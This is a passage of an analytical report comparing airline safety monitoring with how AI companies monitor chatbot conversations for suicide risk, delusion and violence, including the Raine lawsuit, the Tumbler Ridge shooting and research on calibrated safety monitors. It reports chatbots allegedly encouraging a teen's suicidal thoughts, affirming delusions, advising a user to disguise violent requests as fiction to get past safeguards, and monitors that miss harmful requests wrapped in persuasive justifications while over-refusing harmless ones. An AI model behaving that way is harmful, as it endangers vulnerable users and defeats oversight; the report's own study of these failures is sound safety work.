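The same limit applies if the two are swapped. For the Gemini study, ε was at most 0.04, and e^0.04 is about 1.04, so including any one conversation could make a given result at most about 4% more likely. Someone with many conversations has less protection, because the guarantee covers each conversation separately.

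The noise also hides real patterns. In tests on a public dataset, *Urania* (2025) compared topics found with and without formal privacy. The similarity score was 0.72 at the weakest of three privacy settings and 0.27 at the strongest. Rare subjects, which Clio already tends to lose, are the most vulnerable to noise.

### Which conditions Clio meets

Clio partly creates a standard record. Conversations have no common parameters like airspeed, but asking the same question about each one produces comparable answers. The record is incomplete, since the published results of the 2024 study and the 2026 pilot both left out business customers. Clio also supplies a denominator, because every cluster has a size and the sample has a known total. To track trends, however, the company has to use fixed categories, since cluster boundaries change from run to run.

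The operator holds the data and can act on it. Anthropic has removed accounts and can correct its classifiers, but it doesn't act automatically on clusters alone.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, users are roughly as anonymous as pilots are in an airline's trend reports. In safety work, however, Anthropic can trace a cluster of conversations to the accounts involved and ban them, whereas an airline's gatekeeper exists partly to protect pilots from discipline.

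Clio can show that a cluster has doubled in size, but it does not provide limits, so someone still has to decide whether the growth matters and at what point to respond.

Clio also cannot detect danger that isn't in the conversation. If two people receive the same bad medical advice and only one follows it, their conversations may belong in the same cluster.

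## Suicide and delusion among chatbot users: harm that happens outside the log

OpenAI can store every word that a user and ChatGPT exchange, so its record can be as complete as an airline's. But suicide and psychosis happen in the user's life, which the log doesn't cover. An airline learns how a flight ended because the recorder runs until the aircraft has parked or crashed, whereas a chatbot log ends with the last message and doesn't show what happened to the user afterward.

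Suppose three people each write "I've said goodbye to everyone and nobody noticed". One is a novelist trying out a line, one is leaving a job and feels hurt, and one is in danger. If none of them writes again, the three logs end the same way, and they don't show whether the person in danger died, found help or switched to another chatbot.

Earlier messages often make the meaning clearer, for instance if the novelist has pasted in three chapters. ChatGPT can also ask what the user means, which a flight recorder cannot do. But the answer is only the user's own account, and someone who wants to avoid attention can claim to be writing a story.

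### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

OpenAI has tried to count the people who might be in danger. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to three kinds of sensitive conversation, which outside experts reviewed, and then estimated how often the signs appear in real use. The numbers of people in the third column are based on the figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

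| Signs | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows cannot be added up because one person can show several kinds of sign. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

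OpenAI describes these estimates as initial and warns that small differences in method can change them a lot. For example, if 150 of 100,000 users really show signs of suicidal planning, a classifier that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other users will flag about 120 + 100 = 220 people, or 0.22%. If it wrongly flags 2 in 1,000, it will flag about 320, or 0.32%. The estimate rises by almost half with no change in the users, and most of the people flagged are now false alarms.

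Even a perfect count of signs would not measure how many people are ill or later come to harm. OpenAI consulted clinicians, but the agreement figures it published concern ChatGPT's replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to serious mental health situations, and pairs of experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If about half the replies were desirable, they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance. These figures don't measure how often clinicians would agree, from the text alone, that a particular user was psychotic.

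The improvements that OpenAI announced also concern replies. It had updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, and estimated that replies falling short of its guides became 65% to 80% less common in real use. It also tested the model on difficult conversations:

| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Replies meeting the guides, according to automated grading: previous GPT-5 → new GPT-5 |
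|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The two columns use different older models for comparison, so the gap between them doesn't show that the automated grader was too generous. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built its new tests around cases its models were handling badly, and that the error rates do not represent average use. Still, clinicians and automated graders both rated the replies better than those from older models. Neither could observe whether the people who received such replies were better off a month later.

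OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put the company's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new rates. If the October rates still held, the number of people showing signs of suicidal planning would have grown to about 1.35 million a week. OpenAI was also developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

The same update announced a "trusted contact" feature, which would let adults choose someone for ChatGPT to notify when they may need support. Parents could already receive safety notifications about their teenagers. A parent or friend can find out things that aren't in the log, much as an airline's gatekeeper can ask a crew why it came in fast. But OpenAI won't necessarily hear what they learn, so the notification may help the person without the company finding out whether its classifier was right.

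### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and drew him away from his family. No trial has tested these claims.

Part of the complaint concerns monitoring. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems analysed every message and image in real time, and that they:

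- flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%
- flagged two or three messages a week in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April 2025
- recognised injuries in photographs that he uploaded
- stored the fact that he was 16 and had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline"
- gave a score of 0% for self-harm risk to a photograph he sent shortly before his death.

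According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him, although the company could block requests for copyrighted text.

If these figures are right, a count over time would have worked better than a limit on single messages. The last photograph would not have triggered any such limit, whereas a rule such as "ten flagged messages in a week" would have triggered by April. An airline would divide the count by the number of flights. But the total number of messages was also rising here, eventually to more than 650 a day, so the flagged share may have grown much less than the count, or even fallen. Twenty alarming messages in a week from someone in danger still matter, regardless of how many messages about homework that person also sends.

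The complaint also cites OpenAI's claim, in its documentation, that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. But OpenAI later estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a tool that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95% of the time.

The scores are also uncertain evidence of what OpenAI knew. The Raines present them as a record of what the company's systems detected at the time. But they filed the complaint before discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant records, and OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so someone could have run the messages through it after Adam's death. In that case, the scores would show what the classifier could detect, but not that the system produced an alert in April 2025 or that anyone at OpenAI saw one.

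### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, including by getting around its safeguards. These are also one party's claims.

The two accounts partly overlap. The complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and it acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources, which it calls "perfunctory". The log can show how often ChatGPT recommended help and what else it wrote, but not what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had answered differently or ended the conversation.

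In February 2026, a judge combined the Raines' case with 11 others for joint handling (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all the cases until a coordinating judge took over, but the parties still had to try to resolve existing discovery disputes.

The litigation has grown since then. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported about two dozen lawsuits in July, and lawyers for the families expected 50 or more. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit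 Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, from the same day, says the families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

Lawsuits are one of the few ways the public has learned what happened to particular users after their conversations ended, but they are poor data for estimating risk. A case appears only if someone finds the conversations, connects them with the harm and decides to sue. The Raines say they discovered ChatGPT's role only because they searched their son's devices. Dividing 33 lawsuits by 900 million users would therefore not give a useful estimate of risk, and the absence of a lawsuit doesn't show that a user was unharmed.

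### A trial that asked the users

Researchers can get some of the missing information by asking people how they are. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this in a randomised trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of interacting with three kinds of topic:

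| | Options |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice |
| Topic | Personal, non-personal or the participant's own choice |

The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (use that resembles an addiction). They also had more than 300,000 messages, so they could compare the conversations with participants' self-reports.

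The assigned voice and topic had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes, although they changed how people and the chatbot talked to each other. In every group, participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. Because the researchers did not assign the amount of use, this doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems. Loneliness could lead people to use a chatbot more, or another difficulty could lead to both loneliness and heavier use.

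The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it. Its participants may also have little in common with someone who spends more than three hours a day on the service, as the Raines allege their son did. The trial was far too small to study the rarest harms. At the rates OpenAI later reported, 981 ordinary users would include one or two people with explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and probably no more than one with signs of psychosis or mania.

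In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million real conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Signs of emotional involvement were concentrated in a small group of users, so serious trouble in that group might not show up in an overall average.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

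Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied a broader kind of harm through "disempowerment potential", the risk that an exchange leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Claude rated the severity of each of these three risks in about 1.5 million consumer conversations.

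| Severe potential for | Approximate frequency | Implied number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1,150 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 700 |
| Actions against the user's own values | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete personal messages, for example to a partner, which users appeared to send unchanged. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and they increased over the study period. Users rated conversations with more disempowerment potential higher, so their ratings are as unreliable for detecting harm here as they were for the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

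The word "potential" matters because Claude could judge that a reply might strengthen a false belief, but usually not whether the user still held that belief the next day. A few users returned to Claude and described what had happened, for example by expressing regret about a message they had sent. Their cases are more informative, but they leave out everyone who didn't report back. A user who lost a friendship over such a message and never mentioned it would count as a potential case at most.

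### Scoring the replies instead of the users

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, accept that a monitoring system cannot observe psychological harm directly. They propose measuring what the chatbot does instead. They chose eight behaviours that could plausibly contribute to harm and that a grader can recognise in a single reply:

- claiming to be conscious
- claiming human experiences, such as a childhood
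- claiming a physical body
- claiming real emotions
- asking the user to stay or return for the chatbot's own sake
- presenting itself as better than, or a replacement for, human relationships
- promising to agree whatever the evidence
- helping the user to invade someone else's privacy.

These behaviours resemble an airline's list of events more closely than "signs of distress" does. The Raines, for example, allege that ChatGPT told their son it knew him better than his brother did. A grader could mark such a reply as the sixth behaviour without diagnosing the boy or deciding whether the statement affected him. Because the detectors work on the replies, this approach would also make less use of the user's own messages.

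To train the detectors, the researchers generated prompts designed to provoke each behaviour and collected 47,062 replies from several models. A language model labelled every reply three times for each behaviour, and the researchers kept the majority label. One person then checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them. That sample deliberately included many difficult or positive cases, so the figure does not measure accuracy on ordinary conversations.

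The best detector works in two steps. A classifier that needs little compute first looks for possible cases, using a threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of the true cases in the data used to set it. A language model then checks those cases, and the detector flags a behaviour only if both steps find it. On a separate set of human-labelled replies, 86% of its flags were correct and it found 76% of the true cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. It was weakest at detecting claims of emotion, which should not include a polite "I'm happy to help".

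Akpinar and colleagues then applied the detector to real conversations. It flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies in a collection that contains delusion-linked behaviour, and 1.5% of 10,066 replies sampled from WildChat, the public collection of ordinary chats. The difference is in the expected direction, but the two collections also differ in their users and in how researchers gathered them.

The WildChat figure is puzzling too. The detector flags a reply only when the language model also flags it, so it should not flag more replies than the model does on its own, which was only 0.4%. Unless the model gave different answers on separate runs, one of the two figures must be wrong. A company that wanted a baseline for ordinary use would need to resolve the discrepancy first.

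The flagged behaviours also came in clusters. In the delusion-linked conversations, once a behaviour had appeared, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next reply. For example, if a behaviour normally occurs in 5% of replies, a factor of 4 means a 20% chance that it will occur again in the next one.

This supports counting over whole conversations, but it doesn't prove that one such reply leads to another. Suppose a behaviour occurs at random in 10% of the replies in half the conversations and never in the other half. The overall rate is 5%, but after one reply with the behaviour, the chance that the next reply has it too is 10%, because the conversations differ. A rising rate within conversations would be better evidence of a spiral.

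A reply could also endorse a delusion without showing any of the eight behaviours on the list, such as claiming emotions or promising to agree forever. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete and that they chose these behaviours partly because they could measure them. They work at Microsoft, which MLex names as a defendant alongside OpenAI in the coordinated lawsuits. The company therefore has an interest in how people define psychological harm from chatbots, although that doesn't invalidate the measurements.

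### Are the risk factors precursors?

Airlines treat a fast approach as a precursor because a faster aircraft needs more runway to stop, and because investigators have found fast approaches before real accidents. There is a plausible mechanism by which the eight chatbot behaviours could lead to harm, but little evidence about what follows them. Akpinar and colleagues say that someone still has to link the patterns to independently assessed outcomes over time.

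A higher rate of flagged replies among distressed users would not show that the replies harmed them. People who are already unwell might steer a chatbot towards claims of love or consciousness, and isolation could lead to both distress and long, intimate conversations. Even a flag that came before the harm would not rule out either explanation, because the distress could have started before the conversation.

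The evidence would have to connect each group of users with what happened to them. Suppose a company followed a million users for a year, with these invented results:

| Replies received | Users | Seriously harmed within a year | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent risk factors | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Few or none | 990,000 | 99 | 1 |

The group with frequent risk factors has ten times the rate of harm. If that difference remained after the researchers allowed for earlier illness and isolation, the behaviours would be useful precursors, and a company would have good reason to reduce them. But only 10 of the 10,000 people in that group came to serious harm, and 99 of the 109 people harmed were in the other group. Tracking these behaviours would help a company compare two versions of a model, much as an airline compares event rates, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which users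 to contact, let alone report to the police. Akpinar and colleagues warn against using the behaviours to judge individual users.

The current logs contain the first two columns of such a table but not the number harmed. To find a real doubling from 1 to 2 cases per 10,000, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, a study would need roughly

7.84 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) ÷ (0.0002 − 0.0001)² ≈ 235,000 people in each group

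That is hundreds of times as many people as took part in the MIT trial, but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, so the company has enough users. The obstacle is learning which of them had gone to hospital or died. The company would need consent to link accounts with health records, and would then have to protect a database far more sensitive than the conversations alone.

A company could also test whether its chatbot's replies cause harm by staggering the release of an improved model. It could give the new version to randomly chosen users a few weeks early and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. OpenAI's October 2025 update might have been an opportunity for this, since the company estimated that the update greatly reduced the replies it considered harmful. If such replies cause harm, users given the update early should fare better than those still waiting for it.

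Loneliness and emotional dependence are much more common than suicide, so a smaller study would be enough to measure them. Every few months, a company could ask a random sample of consenting users the MIT trial's questions and compare their answers with the flags on the replies they had received. The survey would miss users who had died and might miss those having a psychotic episode, so it would work best for the milder harms.

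## The Tumbler Ridge account: deciding which flagged conversations to act on

A company may never learn from its logs which users came to harm through suicide or delusion. But in June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a dangerous user. Staff read the conversations and banned the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the account's owner carried out one of the deadliest shootings in Canadian history.

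### From the flag to the attack

OpenAI scans ChatGPT for misuse, including conversations that might further violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The scan flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Van Dort writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they judged that it did not show "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

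On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at the school, and then herself (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

She had also used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system that tries to recognise banned users when they return, but the company found this account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police. An airline that finds a fast approach keeps recording the same aircraft, whereas a ban can split a user's record across accounts. Unless the company links them, anyone reviewing the second account lacks the history that made the first look alarming.

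*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (The Canadian Press, 2026) summarises a *Mother Jones* article, which said that ChatGPT had described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised the user to get around its safeguards by presenting requests as fiction. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers a later media report alleging that ChatGPT also gave advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. If that timing is right, some of these conversations may have taken place after the June ban.

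### Target, means and timing

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026. She writes that OpenAI has made its referral criteria more flexible because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. This implies that reviewers had previously looked for these three elements. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases, and OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

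The old test resembled an airline event that requires several recorded values at once. Requiring all three elements excludes a lot of idle talk. But an aircraft cannot leave its airspeed out of the record, whereas a user can easily leave out a date. Three invented conversations show what the looser criteria change:

| Conversation | Elements present | Old test | Looser criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
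| A user names a workplace, a weapon they own and a date | All three | Refer | Refer |
| A user returns to scenes of a shooting for several days, with no real place or date | None | Do not refer | Possibly refer |
| A novelist writes the same scenes for a chapter | None | Do not refer | Possibly refer |

The second and third conversations could contain exactly the same words. Under the looser criteria, reviewers can catch the dangerous user only by judging who is writing, and they will mistake some novelists for dangerous users.

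O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have loosened its criteria before the attack. By then it had already closed the June account. An airline that changes a limit can check its stored flights against the new one. OpenAI could similarly have re-reviewed the accounts it had already banned for violence, a far smaller task than screening every user, but O'Leary doesn't mention such a review.

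Her statement that the account would now qualify was also made with hindsight. A fairer test would have reviewers apply the new criteria to this account and others from June 2025, without knowing the outcomes, and count how many they referred. The new criteria would be a clear improvement if reviewers referred this account and few others. If they referred most of the accounts, the attacker's would be included mainly because the criteria were so broad.

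In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Turki reports that the family of a seriously injured girl is suing OpenAI for negligence. A separate dispute over how far the company can keep its safety records private led to an unsealing order in December 2026.

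### How many flagged people are dangerous

Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot in a year and 100 of them are planning a serious attack. A classifier flags 99% of those 100 and 0.1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and few real classifiers are likely to be this good at recognising intentions.

- Dangerous people flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Harmless people flagged: 499,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 500,000
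- Share of flagged people who are dangerous: 99 ÷ 500,099 ≈ 0.02%, or about 1 in 5,050

A flagged person is still about 1,000 times as likely to be dangerous as a random user, but the random user's chance was only 1 in 5 million. A classifier with perfect sensitivity would find just one more attacker. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would help more, but would still leave about 500 harmless people flagged for each dangerous one.

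Staff then have to read the flagged conversations. At ten minutes per person, 500,000 people would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 50 reviewers working full time for a year. A large AI company can afford that. The harder problem is what reviewers can conclude from the text. Suppose a strict test refers 30% of the dangerous people they see and 0.01% of the harmless ones, while a looser test refers 90% and 1%:

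| Group | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | About 500 million | 1 in 5 million |
| Flagged by the classifier | 99 | 500,000 | 1 in 5,050 |
| Referred under the strict test | 30 | 50 | 3 in 8 |
| Referred under the looser test | 89 | 5,000 | 1 in 57 |

The looser test finds 59 more would-be attackers and refers 4,950 more harmless people, or about 84 for each additional attacker. If a police visit prevented one attack in ten, the extra referrals would prevent about six attacks. Many people, but not all, would accept 4,950 mistaken referrals to achieve that. The actual error rates for both tests are probably higher, because reviewers read the same words that led to the classifier's mistakes.

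An airline rarely faces this choice. A false event, such as a sidestep between parallel runways, takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, and the crew may never hear about it. A mistaken referral gives the police someone's name and private conversations, and may bring officers to their door. Van Dort notes that such a visit can startle people and escalate into serious harm. An airline also hides its pilots' names so that it can study their mistakes, but the police can't use a referral that doesn't name the person.

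Airlines can respond to fast approaches by changing the training for everyone, so they also don't need to decide whether a particular one would have ended in a crash. OpenAI can use some of its flags in the same way. If ChatGPT tells users to relabel violent requests as fiction, a grader can find such replies and the company can correct the model without judging which users are dangerous, so each mistaken flag matters much less. Correcting the model would reduce the help available to the next attacker, but it would not alert anyone to a person who has already received that help.

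### Limiting false alarms in advance

A company can choose its false alarm rate before it switches a monitor on. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, workshop paper, July 2026) tests a simple way to do this. Its monitor checks a model's output, not the user's intentions, but the statistics would be the same for either.

A second model, the verifier, scores how safe the text looks after each step. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers take n examples that they know to be safe and choose the highest value for which

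(false alarms among the n examples + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. With 999 safe examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold can wrongly flag up to 49 of them, because (49 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) is 5%. With a limit of 0.1%, it cannot flag any. A limit of 1 in 5 million would require about 5 million safe examples with no false alarms.

This guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples that the researchers might have drawn. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit for all but a small, preset fraction of those sets, but it requires a more cautious threshold.

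On two collections of harmful exchanges, every monitor in the study kept false alarms within the limit. The share of unsafe outputs that they caught, known as power, depended heavily on the verifier. The results on mathematics problems, from the MATH dataset, show the same dependence:

| Dataset | Unsafe output | Source of the score | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineHarm | Harmful reply to a single prompt | Classifier trained on this dataset | Close to 100% |
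| Anthropic Red Teaming | Model gives in to testers over several turns | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | Below 80% |
| MATH | Wrong solution by a small model | Model trained to check each step | Above 90%, with a false alarm limit near 30% |
| MATH | Wrong solution by the same model | The small model's own confidence in its words | About 50%, with the same limit |

Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a monitor is "only as good as its signal". Calibration controls how often the monitor disturbs harmless users, but it cannot add information that the score lacks. A monitor that flagged 5% of conversations at random would satisfy a 5% limit on false alarms but catch only about 5% of the attackers.

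The false-alarm limits in the MATH comparison of verifiers ranged from 5% to 50%. For a chatbot with 500 million users, even a 5% limit would allow false alarms about 25 million people. Such limits suit a monitor that stops a reply or asks a stronger model to check it, since its mistakes do little harm, but they would be far too high for police referrals.

The same method can limit missed cases instead, but it then needs examples known to be dangerous. To promise to miss no more than 5% of attackers, a company would need conversations from at least 19 known attackers, and its monitor would have to catch them all. The company would also have to assume that the next attacker will write like the previous ones.

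### Harmless requests with alarming words

Both guarantees assume that future conversations resemble the examples used for calibration. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, October 2026) shows what can happen when they don't. The researchers set several monitors to flag about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The same monitors flagged 30% to 40% of harmless prompts that contained violent words or imitated attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

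For part of this test, a language model replaced one or two words in ordinary instructions with violent or criminal ones. A second model removed any whose meaning had changed, leaving 236 requests. In one, the user asks for synonyms for "happy" to "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph. Llama-3-8B answered, but a monitor that reads the model's internal activity flagged the request. Gemma-3-12B refused and called the request to "murder" the words concerning. Qwen3-8B at first declined to write a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

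Training on similar examples made some monitors better at ignoring alarming words. But when the researchers set the threshold using only these requests, one of them flagged 59% of the harmless requests that imitated attempts to bypass safeguards, so its false alarms had largely moved from one kind of wording to another.

Dangerous requests can also sound harmless. One prompt presented creating fake invoices as research into fraud prevention. Gemma-3-12B began to explain the techniques, and none of the monitors tested on this example flagged the request. When a persuasive justification was added to harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 had flagged in their plain form, it flagged only 11% of them. If the report in *Mother Jones* is accurate, ChatGPT suggested a similar disguise to the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

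A human reviewer would dismiss the synonyms and the procrastination plan in seconds, so these examples exaggerate the risk of a wrongful referral. They matter more for automatic refusals and for the number of conversations staff must read. The novelist's shooting scene is harder to judge because it has the words and subject matter of a real threat.

### The case for wider referral

OpenAI broke no Canadian law by staying silent, according to Van Dort. Canadian privacy law allows companies to disclose personal information in an emergency but does not require it. The US Stored Communications Act similarly permits disclosure when a provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Each company therefore sets its own threshold for disclosure.

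Van Dort proposes a legal duty to report serious threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. The proposal is modelled on the CyberTipline, through which US companies must report child sexual abuse material they know about. Companies would no longer have to make the hardest judgements themselves. Experts at a shared tipline might also notice someone whom several companies had each flagged once.

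Another argument for wider referral is that other people may know things the log doesn't contain. Under the looser test above, 1 in 57 referred people was dangerous. Suppose the police can check for something, such as a recent threat to a neighbour, that is 20 times as common among dangerous people as among harmless ones. For people with a match, the odds of being dangerous rise from 89:5,000 to about 1,780:5,000, a probability of roughly 1 in 4. Officers could then visit a much smaller group. The check would also help correct the company's mistakes, provided the police treated a referral as a lead, not a finding.

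The comparison with child abuse material is weaker than it looks. A reviewer can usually judge an abuse image from the file alone because it is illegal wherever it appears, whereas a violent scene is usually legal and its meaning depends on the writer's intent. If companies had to report everything their algorithms flagged as a serious threat, the experts could receive the 500,000 false alarms from the earlier example. Van Dort accepts that a reporting law might not settle cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent.

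### Canada's proposed law and its critics

The Canadian government responded by introducing Bill C-34 in June 2026. The text published by the Parliament of Canada would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human. The same rule would also cover suicide and self-harm.

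The bill's chatbot duties do not include notifying the police. A company would have to give a new regulator its criteria for notifying them, "if any", along with the number of notifications, the agencies it notified and the circumstances. A company with no criteria could therefore comply by saying so. The regulator could also issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*.

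The duty to interrupt depends on the user expressing an intention, so, like OpenAI's old test, it could miss someone who writes only fictional scenes. Other duties concern the chatbot's own behaviour and don't depend on the user's honesty. For example, companies would have to reduce the risk that their chatbots encourage acts that could kill or seriously injure someone.

The bill is not yet law. As of 5 December 2026, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked for Criminal Code changes to hold AI companies accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that existing criminal law already applies to technology companies, The Canadian Press reports.

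Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a group campaigning against the bill, objects to it on privacy grounds in the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. A company has to examine a vast number of lawful conversations to find the ones it must interrupt, and people may then avoid asking about terrorism, crime or their own mental health. Neilson also expects companies to pass false positives to the police out of caution, which could give officers private messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain.

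The penalties give companies a reason to be cautious. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts them at up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for the most serious offences. But the bill as introduced sets no penalty for failing to refer a user, so the pressure to refer would have to come from future guidance, lawsuits or fear of another attack. The objection to scanning is stronger because the duty to interrupt is hard to meet without scanning, although OpenAI already scans conversations. The government's legal review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

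The reports to the regulator could supply some of the missing numbers, and the public would learn how many times a company notified the police in a year. But the reports' listed contents don't include how many accounts the company's own systems flagged, or how many of the people it referred turned out to be dangerous. The bill would also keep the circumstances of each notification out of the public report and the data that approved researchers can request. To find out whether a threshold works, someone would have to follow up the referrals and a sample of the flagged accounts that the company decided not to refer.

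## Court orders for ChatGPT conversations: how far safety records are protected

A company that followed up on its police referrals, and on the accounts it decided not to refer, would produce a detailed record of its own mistakes, which people suing the company would want to read. US airlines worried about this too when they began to study their flight data, and the law gave them some protection, though less than they wanted.

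### What the law gives airlines

The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) introduced the main limit on enforcement, 14 CFR 13.401. Under it, the FAA will not use an airline's monitoring data against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must run an approved programme, give the agency aggregate data and report its corrective actions. Airlines and pilots' associations had said they would leave their voluntary programmes if there were no such rule. An earlier draft would have let the FAA use the data for "remedial" enforcement, but the agency dropped that part after most commenters objected.

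The rule protects only the data, so the FAA can still act on conduct that its inspectors observe themselves. For example, if an airline's figures show many fast approaches at one airport, the FAA can send inspectors there.

Other rules limit public disclosure. FAA's *14 CFR Part 193* (2022) explains that airlines had feared anyone could use a freedom of information request to obtain what they gave the FAA. A 1996 statute, 49 U.S.C. 40123, therefore forbids the agency to disclose voluntarily provided safety information if it finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing it and that the information helps the agency do its safety work. Part 193 implements the statute, and FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), an order that dates from 2003, applies it to flight monitoring. Before that order, participating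 airlines had not let even their aggregate data leave the premises. A later statute, U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 44735*, also bars the FAA from publishing such data unless it has removed anything likely to identify the people or companies that submitted them.

All these rules restrict the FAA. But a family suing an airline after a crash asks the airline for its records, and the airline would need a privilege, a right to withhold relevant evidence from a court, to refuse.

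### The Cali and Lexington rulings

US courts have disagreed about whether airlines have such a privilege. The main cases concern the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which pilots voluntarily report mistakes and hazards, rather than recorded flight data. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 40123, can protect both.

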